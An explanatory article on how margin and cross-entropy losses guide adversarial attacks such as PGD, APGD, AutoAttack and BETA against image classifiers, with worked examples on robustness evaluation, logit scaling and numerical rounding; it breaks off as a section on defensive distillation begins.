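# Margin-based loss functions in adversarial attacks and robustness evaluation

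## What does an adversarial attack need a loss function for?

A margin-based loss function uses the gap between two of a classifier's scores to measure how close the classifier is to changing its answer. Researchers use these functions in adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The attacker starts from an input the classifier gets right, such as a photograph of a dog, and changes it slightly, over and over, until the answer flips or the steps run out. The loss function supplies the direction of each change. Evaluators measure robustness as the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still gets right, so a loss function that gives poor directions makes this figure too high.

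### Scores, probabilities and the margin

A classifier takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one number for each class it knows. These raw numbers are the logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on, and the class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. Most neural networks then pass the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

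pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of treating pᵢ as the probability that the input belongs to class i. The softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the answer is the same whether one reads it from the logits or from the probabilities.

Take a model with four classes that gives some input the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and let class 1 be the correct one.

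| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 | 148.41 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. Here the runner-up is class 2, and the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. A negative margin means that the model misclassifies the input. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, here −ln 0.862, or about 0.149. Developers train most classifiers by minimizing the cross-entropy, and an attacker can maximize it instead. An attacker can also maximize the negative of the margin, called the margin loss or Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which is −2 here. In this example, the margin loss depends only on the logits of classes 1 and 2, while the cross-entropy depends on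 all four logits through the sum in the softmax.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it is close to one the model classifies correctly. "Close" needs a definition, because otherwise the attacker could replace a photo of a dog with one of a cat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says that every evaluation should state a threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, what changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker knows.

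The perturbation budget is the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. A common measure of the change is the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate of the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value in the picture at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. The permitted images fill a small cube around the original, called the l-infinity ball. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 under ordinary straight-line distance.

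Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within such a cube. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models of this kind are highly limited, but they argue that the definition is precise enough to test, and that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute how the output responds to any change in the input. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or only the final answer. Evaluators usually assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if its design is public.

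An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. In the four-class example, an untargeted attacker only needs another logit to exceed class 1's, and class 2's is the obvious candidate. An attacker targeting class 4 must raise the lowest logit above all the others. Targeted attacks are still useful to someone who would accept any error, since they can target each wrong class in turn and keep the best result. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a substitute for this procedure that needs less computation but is often less accurate.

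### Why the error count gives no direction

An attacker wants the classifier to make an error on an input it currently classifies correctly, so the natural function to maximise is the zero-one loss. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) defines this loss as 0 when the correct class has a strictly higher score than every other class and 1 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error.

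Suppose the attacker alters the input slightly and the logits move from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (4.5, 3.4, 1, 0). The attack has made progress, because the margin has fallen from 2 to 1.1 and the cross-entropy has risen from 0.149 to 0.318. The zero-one loss, however, stays at 0 until the logit for class 2 reaches the logit for class 1.

Efficient attacks use gradients. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each coordinate of the input, and together they give the direction in which the function rises fastest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, far too many to search by trying combinations, but a single gradient computation covers all of them. The zero-one loss, however, is flat on both sides of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and gives an attacker no direction in which to change the image.

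Because the error count has no slope to follow, the attacker instead maximises a surrogate loss that does. Cross-entropy and the margin loss are both surrogates. There is no single correct surrogate. Carlini and Wagner found the requirement "the model must answer class t" too non-linear for existing optimisers to handle directly, so they compared seven candidate functions by experiment.

Attacks on data other than images make the same substitution. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) attacks models that label the nodes of a network, where one node can have several labels. The usual surrogates assume exactly one correct class, so the paper introduces one based on the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Nodes that the model classifies very confidently lie on the flat parts and contribute almost no gradient. The attack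 therefore concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to flip a label. This effect is useful in that paper, but it also shows how much of an attack's behaviour comes from the surrogate rather than the model.

A surrogate loss cannot replace the error count for scoring classifiers. Le and colleagues proved that a loss ranks classifiers in the same order as their error counts, on every dataset, only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. Any such loss is as flat as the error count, so a loss with usable slopes must rank some pair of classifiers differently. Evaluators therefore have good reason to guide the attack with the surrogate and count the errors at the end, as they already do.

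### One step of projected gradient descent

The most common way to follow a surrogate is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack models and to train more resistant ones. With a loss L and a step size α, one step replaces the current image x by

Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The attacker first computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the slope of the loss for each colour value, and keeps only the sign of each slope. This makes sense under an l-infinity budget, because the limit applies to each value separately and there is no reason to move one value less than another. The attacker then moves each value by α in the direction of its slope's sign. A slope of 0.001 therefore moves a colour value exactly as far as a slope of 10 does, and only a slope of exactly zero leaves it unchanged.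 Finally, the projection Π brings back any value that has left the permitted cube or the valid range of colours.

Consider one colour value that starts at 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If its slope stays positive, four steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. If the slope turns negative later, because other parts of the image have changed in the meantime, the value starts to move down again. (The word "descent" is a leftover from training, where the aim is to reduce the loss. Here the attacker climbs.)

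Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the cube instead of the original image, and on CIFAR-10 they used these same settings, a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Their trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell as the attack took more steps. It was 56.1% after one large step along the sign of the gradient, an older method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% after twenty.

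The fixed step size is a weakness because an attacker taking large steps keeps jumping over the best points, while one taking very small steps never gets far from the start. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the loss levels off after a few iterations at almost any fixed step size, so extra iterations help little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the attack.

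APGD begins with a step size of twice the budget, enough to cross the whole cube. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move. This momentum damps sudden changes of direction while the steps are large. The step size is reviewed at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves it if either fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far. The search therefore moves from exploring the cube to refining a promising point, and the user chooses only the number of iterations.

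On 43 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks, APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD in 32 cases. The average gain was modest, with 54.00% of images still classified correctly under APGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. The greater benefit is probably that users don't have to pick a step size and risk picking a bad one.

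### What a surviving input proves

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Computing the true value requires determining, for each input, whether any point within the budget fools the model, which is infeasible for most networks. An attack can prove that an input is not robust by finding an adversarial example, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner note that they are much harder to carry out in practice.

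Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a single successful attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Scionis and colleagues observe that high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that a standard evaluation cannot show which.

An attack can be weak because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead or stop the attack although adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues found such masking in seven of nine defences from a single conference, and they trace it to several causes. A defence may contain an operation that has no slope or is numerically unstable. It may add randomness, so that a gradient computed once does not match the model's average behaviour. Or it may chain so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to nothing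 or blows up. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes recover a useful gradient just by changing the loss function.

Since any one attack may fail for reasons of its own, Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed ensemble, AutoAttack:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which is a margin loss divided by a gap between logits, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
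- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, also aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer instead of the highest loss within a budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes, uses no gradients and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

The gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each, with the same settings for every model. Croce and Hein proposed the ensemble as a minimum test for new defences. It has become the usual test, and RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, still ranks by it in 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, with robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at the 8/255 budget.

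AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, still classified 44.75% and 44.28% of images correctly under the two APGD attacks, 44.75% under FAB and 53.10% under Square Attack. Its accuracy under the four combined was 44.04%, lower than under any single attack, because the attacks had not all succeeded on the same images.

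## What is a margin loss, and when does it find an attack that cross-entropy misses?

With k for the correct class, the margin loss can be written as

margin loss = max over j ≠ k of (zⱼ − zₖ)

The margin loss rises towards zero as the highest wrong-class score approaches the correct class's score, and it turns positive once a wrong class scores higher. Carlini and Wagner chose it in 2016 after trying several functions, because it worked best.

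### The seven candidates of 2016

Carlini and Wagner did not fix a perturbation budget. They looked for the smallest change that makes a model answer a chosen target class t, and they did this by minimising

distance from the original + c · f(x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, c is a positive weight, and f is a function that should be zero or less exactly when the model classifies x′ as t. They compared seven choices of f on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each choice, they searched for a good c in 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. The table gives their results for randomly chosen targets, using straight-line (Euclidean) distance and pixel values from 0 to 1.

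| Function f | Mean distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability, rescaled | 3.58 | 100% |
| Gap between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
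| Gap between logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

The mean distance covers only successful attacks, so the low figure of 3.22 comes from the easier 44% of cases. Among the functions that always succeeded, the gap between logits needed the smallest changes, and cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger. Three other functions missed around half of the targets, so Carlini and Wagner's description of cross-entropy as the worst of the seven is fair only among the functions that never failed.

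They explain this by the weight c, which must be large enough to outweigh the distance term before the attack can leave the original image. For cross-entropy, they measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the attack is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large at the end, and the attack overshoots nearby solutions. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, so one value of c suits the whole path.

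This is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it looks. The tiny slope at the start fits a loss based on the target's probability pₜ better than one based on its logarithm, because the derivative of −ln pₜ with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − pₜ), which is close to −1 when pₜ is small. The fifth function in the table also uses that logarithm, and it did nearly as well as the logit gap. The printed formulas for the first and fifth functions seem to contain misprints (the first has the wrong sign for a targeted attack, and the fifth takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive), so it is hard to know how they actually differed. And c plays no part in PGD, which has a fixed budget and no distance term.

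For their final attack, Carlini and Wagner changed the cut-off from zero to an adjustable level:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of (zᵢ − zₜ), −κ )

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed every other logit before the attack stops increasing the gap. At κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's usual setting, the loss doesn't reward going beyond the decision boundary. At κ = 20, the attack continues until the gap is 20. A larger gap makes an image made for one model more likely to fool another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data and found that the share of images that transferred rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second model used defensive distillation, the same result required κ = 40. This defence produces logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient had rounded to zero in earlier attacks.

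Most later evaluations fix a budget and accept any error. The attacker then drops the cut-off and maximises the margin loss itself.

### The sign of the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner wanted a function that crosses zero exactly where the model's answer changes. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) generalized this requirement to attacks with a fixed budget. If the largest value of zⱼ − zₖ over every wrong class j and every point within the budget is positive, the point that reaches it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within the budget.

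If the margin loss is positive at a permitted point, some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct class, so the model errs there. If the maximum is negative, the correct class has the highest logit at every permitted point, so the model makes no errors on them. If the maximum is exactly zero, there is a tie, and whether the model errs depends on whether ties count as errors. This proof holds however the model computes its logits. Robey and colleagues note that Sven Gowal and colleagues had a similar result in 2019, but only for linear functions.

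Unlike the error count, the margin loss has a nonzero slope almost everywhere. For a single input, its maximum shows whether a successful attack exists, just as the maximum of the error count does. The attacker therefore loses nothing by switching to the margin loss, provided that the attack finds the maximum.

### Why a higher cross-entropy need not mean an error

Cross-entropy also depends on the gaps zⱼ − zₖ, but it adds them up:

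cross-entropy = ln( 1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₖ) )

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. With only two classes the sum has a single term, so cross-entropy rises whenever the margin loss rises, and both losses peak at the same points. The model errs once cross-entropy passes ln 2, or about 0.693. With three or more classes, several wrong classes that are each slightly behind can add up to more than one wrong class that is ahead.

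Le and colleagues worked out how wide the resulting overlap is. A correctly classified input can have any cross-entropy from just above zero to just below the logarithm of the number of classes. A misclassified input can have any value from ln 2 upwards. The overlap therefore runs from 0.693 to 2.303 for ten classes, and up to 6.908 for a thousand. Within this range, you cannot tell from the cross-entropy alone whether the model is right.

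Robey and colleagues give an example that is easy to check with ten classes. Suppose that on one permitted image the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The model is still right, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11, or 2.21. On another permitted image, the model gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The model is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first image and report that the attack failed.

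### A linear model on which cross-entropy fails

These probabilities are invented, and one might doubt that a real classifier would offer both choices around the same input. Robey and colleagues therefore also built a small classifier in which it happens. The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the three logits are

z = (−x₂, −x₁, x₁)

The input (0, −1) belongs to class 1 and gives the logits (1, 0, 0). The attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in straight-line distance.

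Call the perturbation (a, b). The logits become (1 − b, −a, a). Raising b lowers the logit of the correct class. Changing a raises one wrong class and lowers the other by the same amount. The cross-entropy is

ln( 1 + (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) · eᵇ⁻¹ )

For any given a, this grows with b, so the attacker should spend whatever budget remains on b, which gives b = √(0.64 − a²). It remains to choose a. Taking the logarithm of the product inside the brackets and dropping the constant leaves the function

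ln(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) + √(0.64 − a²)

Its slope is tanh(a) − a/√(0.64 − a²). For positive a, the first term is smaller than a. The second is larger than a, because the square root is at most 0.8. The slope is therefore negative, and by symmetry the function also falls when a moves below zero. The maximum is at a = 0, and the attacker who maximises cross-entropy ends at the perturbation (0, 0.8). (Robey and colleagues read this maximum off a plot, and the derivative confirms it.)

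With the margin loss, the attacker treats the two wrong classes separately. The gap between class 3 and class 1 is a − (1 − b), or a + b − 1. This is linear, and within a circle of radius 0.8 it is largest at a = b = 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566, where it equals 0.131. By symmetry, class 2 reaches the same gap at (−0.566, 0.566), so the attacker can use either point.

| | Original input | Maximum of cross-entropy | Maximum of margin loss |
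|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.566, 0.566) |
| Logits | (1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.576 | 0.379 | 0.399 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.551 | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| Margin loss | −1 | −0.2 | 0.131 |
| Model's answer | class 1 | class 1 | class 3 |

Maximising cross-entropy lowers the correct class's probability further, to 0.379, but splits the rest equally between the two wrong classes, so neither overtakes the correct class. Maximising the margin loss leaves the correct class with slightly more probability but gives most of the remainder to class 3.

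The attack on cross-entropy fails here even though it finds the exact maximum, so more steps or a better step size would only lead it to the same point. It could still succeed by luck if it started from a random point, passed through a misclassified point on the way and kept that point. The nearest misclassified points are about 0.707 away, and for every budget between 0.707 and 1, including the 0.8 used here, the model still correctly classifies the point where cross-entropy is highest.

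The example depends on the distance measure. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.8, the attacker can set both coordinates to 0.8, and the point that maximizes cross-entropy is then adversarial too. But maximizing cross-entropy can also miss an attack under an l-infinity budget. Suppose a model has a single input x and logits (0.95, x, −0.9x, −0.9x), class 1 is correct, and the attacker starts at x = 0 and can change x by up to 1. At x = 1, class 2 wins and the cross-entropy is 0.86. At x = −1, the logits of classes 3 and 4 both reach 0.90 and class 1 still wins, but the cross-entropy is 1.11, its highest value in the range.

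### Different objectives for attack and training

Robey and colleagues draw a wider conclusion about adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. Researchers usually describe this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to raise the number of errors and the defender tries to lower it. The standard method replaces the error count with cross-entropy for both sides.

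Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound only for the defender. Cross-entropy, with logarithms taken to base 2, is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so if the defender reduces the average cross-entropy to 0.1, the error rate is at most 10%. An attacker who raises cross-entropy gets no such guarantee, because raising an upper bound on the error rate does not necessarily raise the error rate itself. Robey and colleagues therefore propose that the defender keep minimising cross-entropy while the attacker maximises the margin loss. The two objectives are no longer exact opposites, so the game is not zero-sum.

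This leads to an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack). For each wrong class j, it starts from a random point within the budget and takes projected gradient steps that increase zⱼ − zₖ. It then keeps the result with the largest gap. The target class only has to score higher than the correct class, whereas Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack requires it to score higher than every other class. Treating the classes separately also avoids the sudden changes of slope that occur in the margin loss when one runner-up replaces another.

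Robey and colleagues compared BETA, run for 30 steps per class, with AutoAttack on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, using the usual 8/255 budget. The top model's robust accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. Across the nine models, robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA, a difference of 3 to 17 images out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. BETA ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average.

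That is a good result for such a simple attack, but it is little evidence about how the margin loss compares with cross-entropy. AutoAttack already contains a targeted APGD attack on the DLR loss, which has the same sign as the gap between logits. Robey and colleagues ran this attack alone, also for 30 steps, and it matched BETA on one model and did slightly better on the other eight. BETA is faster than AutoAttack because it takes about 270 gradient steps per image, while an image that survives all of AutoAttack goes through roughly 1,900, plus the queries of Square Attack. A targeted APGD attack with 30 steps would save about as much time.

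A comparison with ordinary PGD tests the margin loss more directly. On a smaller network that Robey and colleagues trained against ten-step PGD, robust accuracy was 46.74% under ten-step PGD, 45.91% under forty-step PGD and 43.64% under ten-step BETA. This gap of 2 to 3 points between PGD and BETA is much larger than any difference between BETA and AutoAttack. However, BETA takes ten steps for each of nine classes, or 90 gradient steps in total, and uses nine starting points, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the loss function.

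Robey and colleagues report that training with their method, BETA, removes robust overfitting, in which a model's robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with each method. With ordinary PGD training, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 46.74% at its best to 39.90% at the end. With ten-step BETA training, it went from 45.67% to 45.39%. This helps developers who train to the end, but they can also stop at the best point, where the two networks were about equally robust, with 44.36% and 44.32% accuracy under APGD. If cross-entropy guided attacks during training as poorly as the theory allows, one would expect a clearer difference at the best point too.

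The cost grows with the number of classes. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need 999 separate attacks per image, and training repeats them throughout. In his thesis, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also raises the objection that BETA training computes a perturbation for every class and then throws all but one away. One remedy that Robey and colleagues propose is to train on all of them, with larger weights for those with larger gaps. They derive the weights from a smoothed version of the maximum:

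(1/μ) · ln Σ exp( μ(zⱼ − zₖ) )

where a larger μ means less smoothing. They describe this as a lower bound on the true maximum, which would preserve the guarantee for the attacker. It is in fact an upper bound, and it can be positive while every gap is negative, for the same reason that cross-entropy can be high without an error. The slip does little damage, since the attacker in this version still maximises each gap separately.

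### When the budget covers a whole dataset

The sign of the margin loss shows whether an attack succeeded against one model on one input. But evaluators usually want to compare models over thousands of inputs, and if they average the loss, its size also affects the result. Suppose that, after an attack, model A gets nine inputs out of ten wrong by a margin of 0.01 each and the tenth right by a margin of 10. Its average margin loss is −0.99. Model B gets all ten right by a margin of 0.5, so its average is −0.5. Model A has the lower average loss and so appears more robust, although it is wrong on 90% of the inputs.

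Le and colleagues call this surrogate loss misalignment and study it for distributional attacks. An ordinary evaluation gives every image the same budget, but a distributional attack limits only the average change over the dataset, so the attacker can leave the hardest images alone and change others more. They prove that for any positive budget there are a dataset and two models for which the first model has no errors under the worst attack and the second has an error rate as close to 100% as one likes, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss. The theorem covers the margin loss and the DLR loss as well as cross-entropy. It does not contradict the result of Robey and colleagues, which uses only the sign of the loss on a single input.

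The proof allows arbitrary models, so it does not show how often such reversals occur. Le and colleagues looked for them among trained CIFAR-10 networks, comparing one reference model with eight others. They point to one that had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference model under attack. They also found reversals on single images, but they had picked those images for that purpose. These tests show that reversals happen between trained models, but not how often.

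Their own attack uses a margin to find candidate points and the error count to choose among them. For each image, the search follows the gradient of zⱼ − zₖ for a few of the highest-scoring wrong classes. Once the predicted class changes, the search repeatedly halves the distance between the last correct point and the first wrong one to find a misclassified point close to the boundary. A second stage then distributes the shared budget among these points to cause as many errors as possible. This stage needs no gradients because it only chooses from a finite list of points.

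With a limit on the average squared change, this search brought the mean accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 models down to 29.52%. When Le and colleagues took the points from APGD instead, accuracy was 40.41% with cross-entropy and 43.40% with the DLR loss. But when they gave each image its own fixed budget, the search did slightly worse than either version of APGD. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 58.54% under the search, 58.39% under APGD with cross-entropy, 57.58% under APGD with the DLR loss and 55.54% under AutoAttack. Searching for the nearest error is useful when attackers can change one image less and use what is left of the limit on another, which separate budgets don't allow.

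### A correct objective can be hard to climb

Robey and colleagues' guarantee applies to the true maximum of the margin loss. For a linear model, that maximum is easy to compute, as in the three-class example. For a deep network, the loss has many local peaks, and a gradient attack may stop at a peak where the loss is still negative, even though a misclassified point exists elsewhere within the budget.

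The comparison with AutoAttack is direct evidence of such failures. Robust accuracy was higher under BETA than under AutoAttack for all nine models, so for each model there were images on which AutoAttack found an adversarial example and BETA did not. On those images, the margin loss had a positive maximum that BETA failed to reach.

Carlini and Wagner's table shows a much larger effect. The attack on logits reached every target, while the attack on probabilities reached 44% of them. The two cut-off functions are equally good by the sign criterion. Softmax keeps the classes in order, so the gap between probabilities has the same sign as the gap between logits, and both functions reach zero at exactly the same images. But when a model is confident, the probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input, so the gap between them is almost flat where the attack begins. The gap between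 logits avoids this problem, although it can still direct an attack towards the wrong class if the initial runner-up is not the easiest class to reach.

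## Why does multiplying the logits by a constant change what an attack finds?

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive constant does not change its predictions, because the classes keep their order. Its adversarial examples and true robust accuracy therefore stay the same. But the softmax probabilities change, and with them the cross-entropy and its gradient, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy may succeed on half the images at one scale and almost none at another. Part of this effect comes from rounding. The rest would remain even with unlimited numerical precision, because the scale sets how much each wrong class counts in the gradient.

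### The gradient of a rescaled cross-entropy

Call the constant a and the correct class y. The cross-entropy of the rescaled logits is

−a·z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(a·zⱼ)

and its gradient with respect to the input is

a · [ Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ − (1 − p_y)∇z_y ]

The sum in the gradient runs over the wrong classes, and the probabilities are those of the rescaled logits. (Croce and Hein print this formula for a = 1.) The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so this factor can move outside the bracket:

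a(1 − p_y) · [ Σ wᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y ],  with wᵢ = exp(a·zᵢ) / Σ exp(a·zⱼ)

Both sums now run over the wrong classes only, and the weights wᵢ are a softmax over those classes, so they add up to one. The bracket is a weighted average of the wrong classes' gradients minus the correct class's gradient, and it sets the direction of the attack. The factor in front affects only the gradient's length. PGD under an l-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the length has no effect. Under an l2 budget, attackers commonly divide the gradient by its length, which also removes the factor.

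In exact arithmetic, the scale affects the attack only by changing the weights. When a is large, nearly all the weight falls on the runner-up, and the bracket becomes the gradient of the margin loss. When a is close to zero, every wrong class has the same weight, even one with no chance of winning, so the attack lowers the correct class's logit relative to the plain average of the others.

Multiplying the logits by a constant can turn a failed attack into a successful one. In the three-class linear model of Robey and colleagues, cross-entropy is highest at the perturbation (0, 0.8), where the model still classifies correctly. Doubling the logits moves the maximum to about (0.48, 0.64) or its mirror image, and the model misclassifies at both. Any factor above about 1.35 has this effect.

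### The four-class example at four scales

Take again the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with class 1 correct.

| Scale a | Rescaled logits | Weights of classes 2, 3 and 4 | Factor a(1 − p₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 50, 30, 10, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 500, 300, 100, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 10⁻⁸⁵ |

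The attacks at scales 10 and 100 fail because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, they would be margin-loss attacks with very short gradients, and a sign step ignores the gradient's length. But evaluators typically use single precision, which stores each number with 24 significant binary digits, so adding a positive number smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 1 gives exactly 1.

Software usually subtracts the highest logit from every logit before computing the exponentials, so that none of them overflows. The correct class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum in the softmax, and the runner-up contributes exp(−margin). Once the rescaled margin passes 24 · ln 2 ≈ 16.6, the sum rounds to 1 in single precision, so the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the coefficient of ∇z_y is exactly zero. The coefficients of the wrong classes stay nonzero, because single precision can store very small numbers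 when they aren't added to 1. The attack therefore still raises the runner-up's logit, but its gradient no longer includes the correct class's logit.

At a margin of about 104, exp(−margin) falls below the smallest positive number that single precision can hold, and it underflows to zero as well. Every coefficient is then zero, so the sign of the gradient is zero and the image doesn't move. An attack can stall at smaller margins, because small slopes in the network can push more entries to zero as the gradient passes back through it.

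This invented example with two colour values, A and B, illustrates the effect on the attack's steps. Raising A by one unit doesn't change the logit of class 1, but it increases that of class 2 by 1 and lowers those of classes 3 and 4 by 2 and 1 respectively. Raising B by one unit increases the logit of class 1 by 2 and that of class 2 by 1, so it makes the model safer.

| Attack | Bracket for A | Step for A | Bracket for B | Step for B |
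|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, a = 0.1 | −0.54 | down | −1.61 | down |
| Cross-entropy, a = 1 | 0.57 | up | −1.16 | down |
| Cross-entropy, a = 10, exact | 1.00 | up | −1.00 | down |
| Cross-entropy, a = 10, single precision | – | up | – | up |
| Cross-entropy, a = 100, single precision | – | none | – | none |
| Margin loss, any of these scales | 1.00 | up | −1.00 | down |

At a = 0.1, the attack lowers A, because the losses of classes 3 and 4 outweigh the gain of class 2. At a = 10, rounding removes the correct class from the calculation, and the attack raises B, which widens the margin it is meant to reduce.

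### Where scale still matters for the margin loss

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant a multiplies the gradient of the margin loss by a, giving a(∇zⱼ − ∇z_y), where y is the true class and j is the highest-scoring other class. This doesn't change the gradient's direction. Attacks that use the sign of the gradient, or divide it by its length, therefore take the same steps at any scale that doesn't cause numerical overflow or underflow.

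An attacker who adds the raw gradient to the image does not have this protection. With a fixed step size, logits 100 times larger make every step 100 times longer.

Scale also matters when the attacker adds the loss to another term. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the weight c multiplies the margin loss, so multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect as multiplying c by 100. On MNIST, they found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. If the model's logits were 100 times larger, the useful range for c would be 0.001 to 0.01. Their search for c can still find a suitable value if it covers a wide enough range. Their confidence parameter κ also needs rescaling, because it is measured in units of logits.

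Croce and Hein note that a sufficiently extreme rescaling could hide the gradient of the margin loss too. In single precision this would take logits near 10³⁸ or gradients near 10⁻⁴⁵, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. In half precision the largest value is 65,504, so a much less extreme rescaling would be enough. The division in the DLR loss removes the dependence on scale.

### Defensive distillation

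Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016 to protect any standard neural network. The developer first trains a network while dividing its logits by a temperature T before the softmax. The developer then labels the training images with this network's probabilities instead of single classes, and trains a second network on those labels, again at temperature T. After training, the second network runs without the division.

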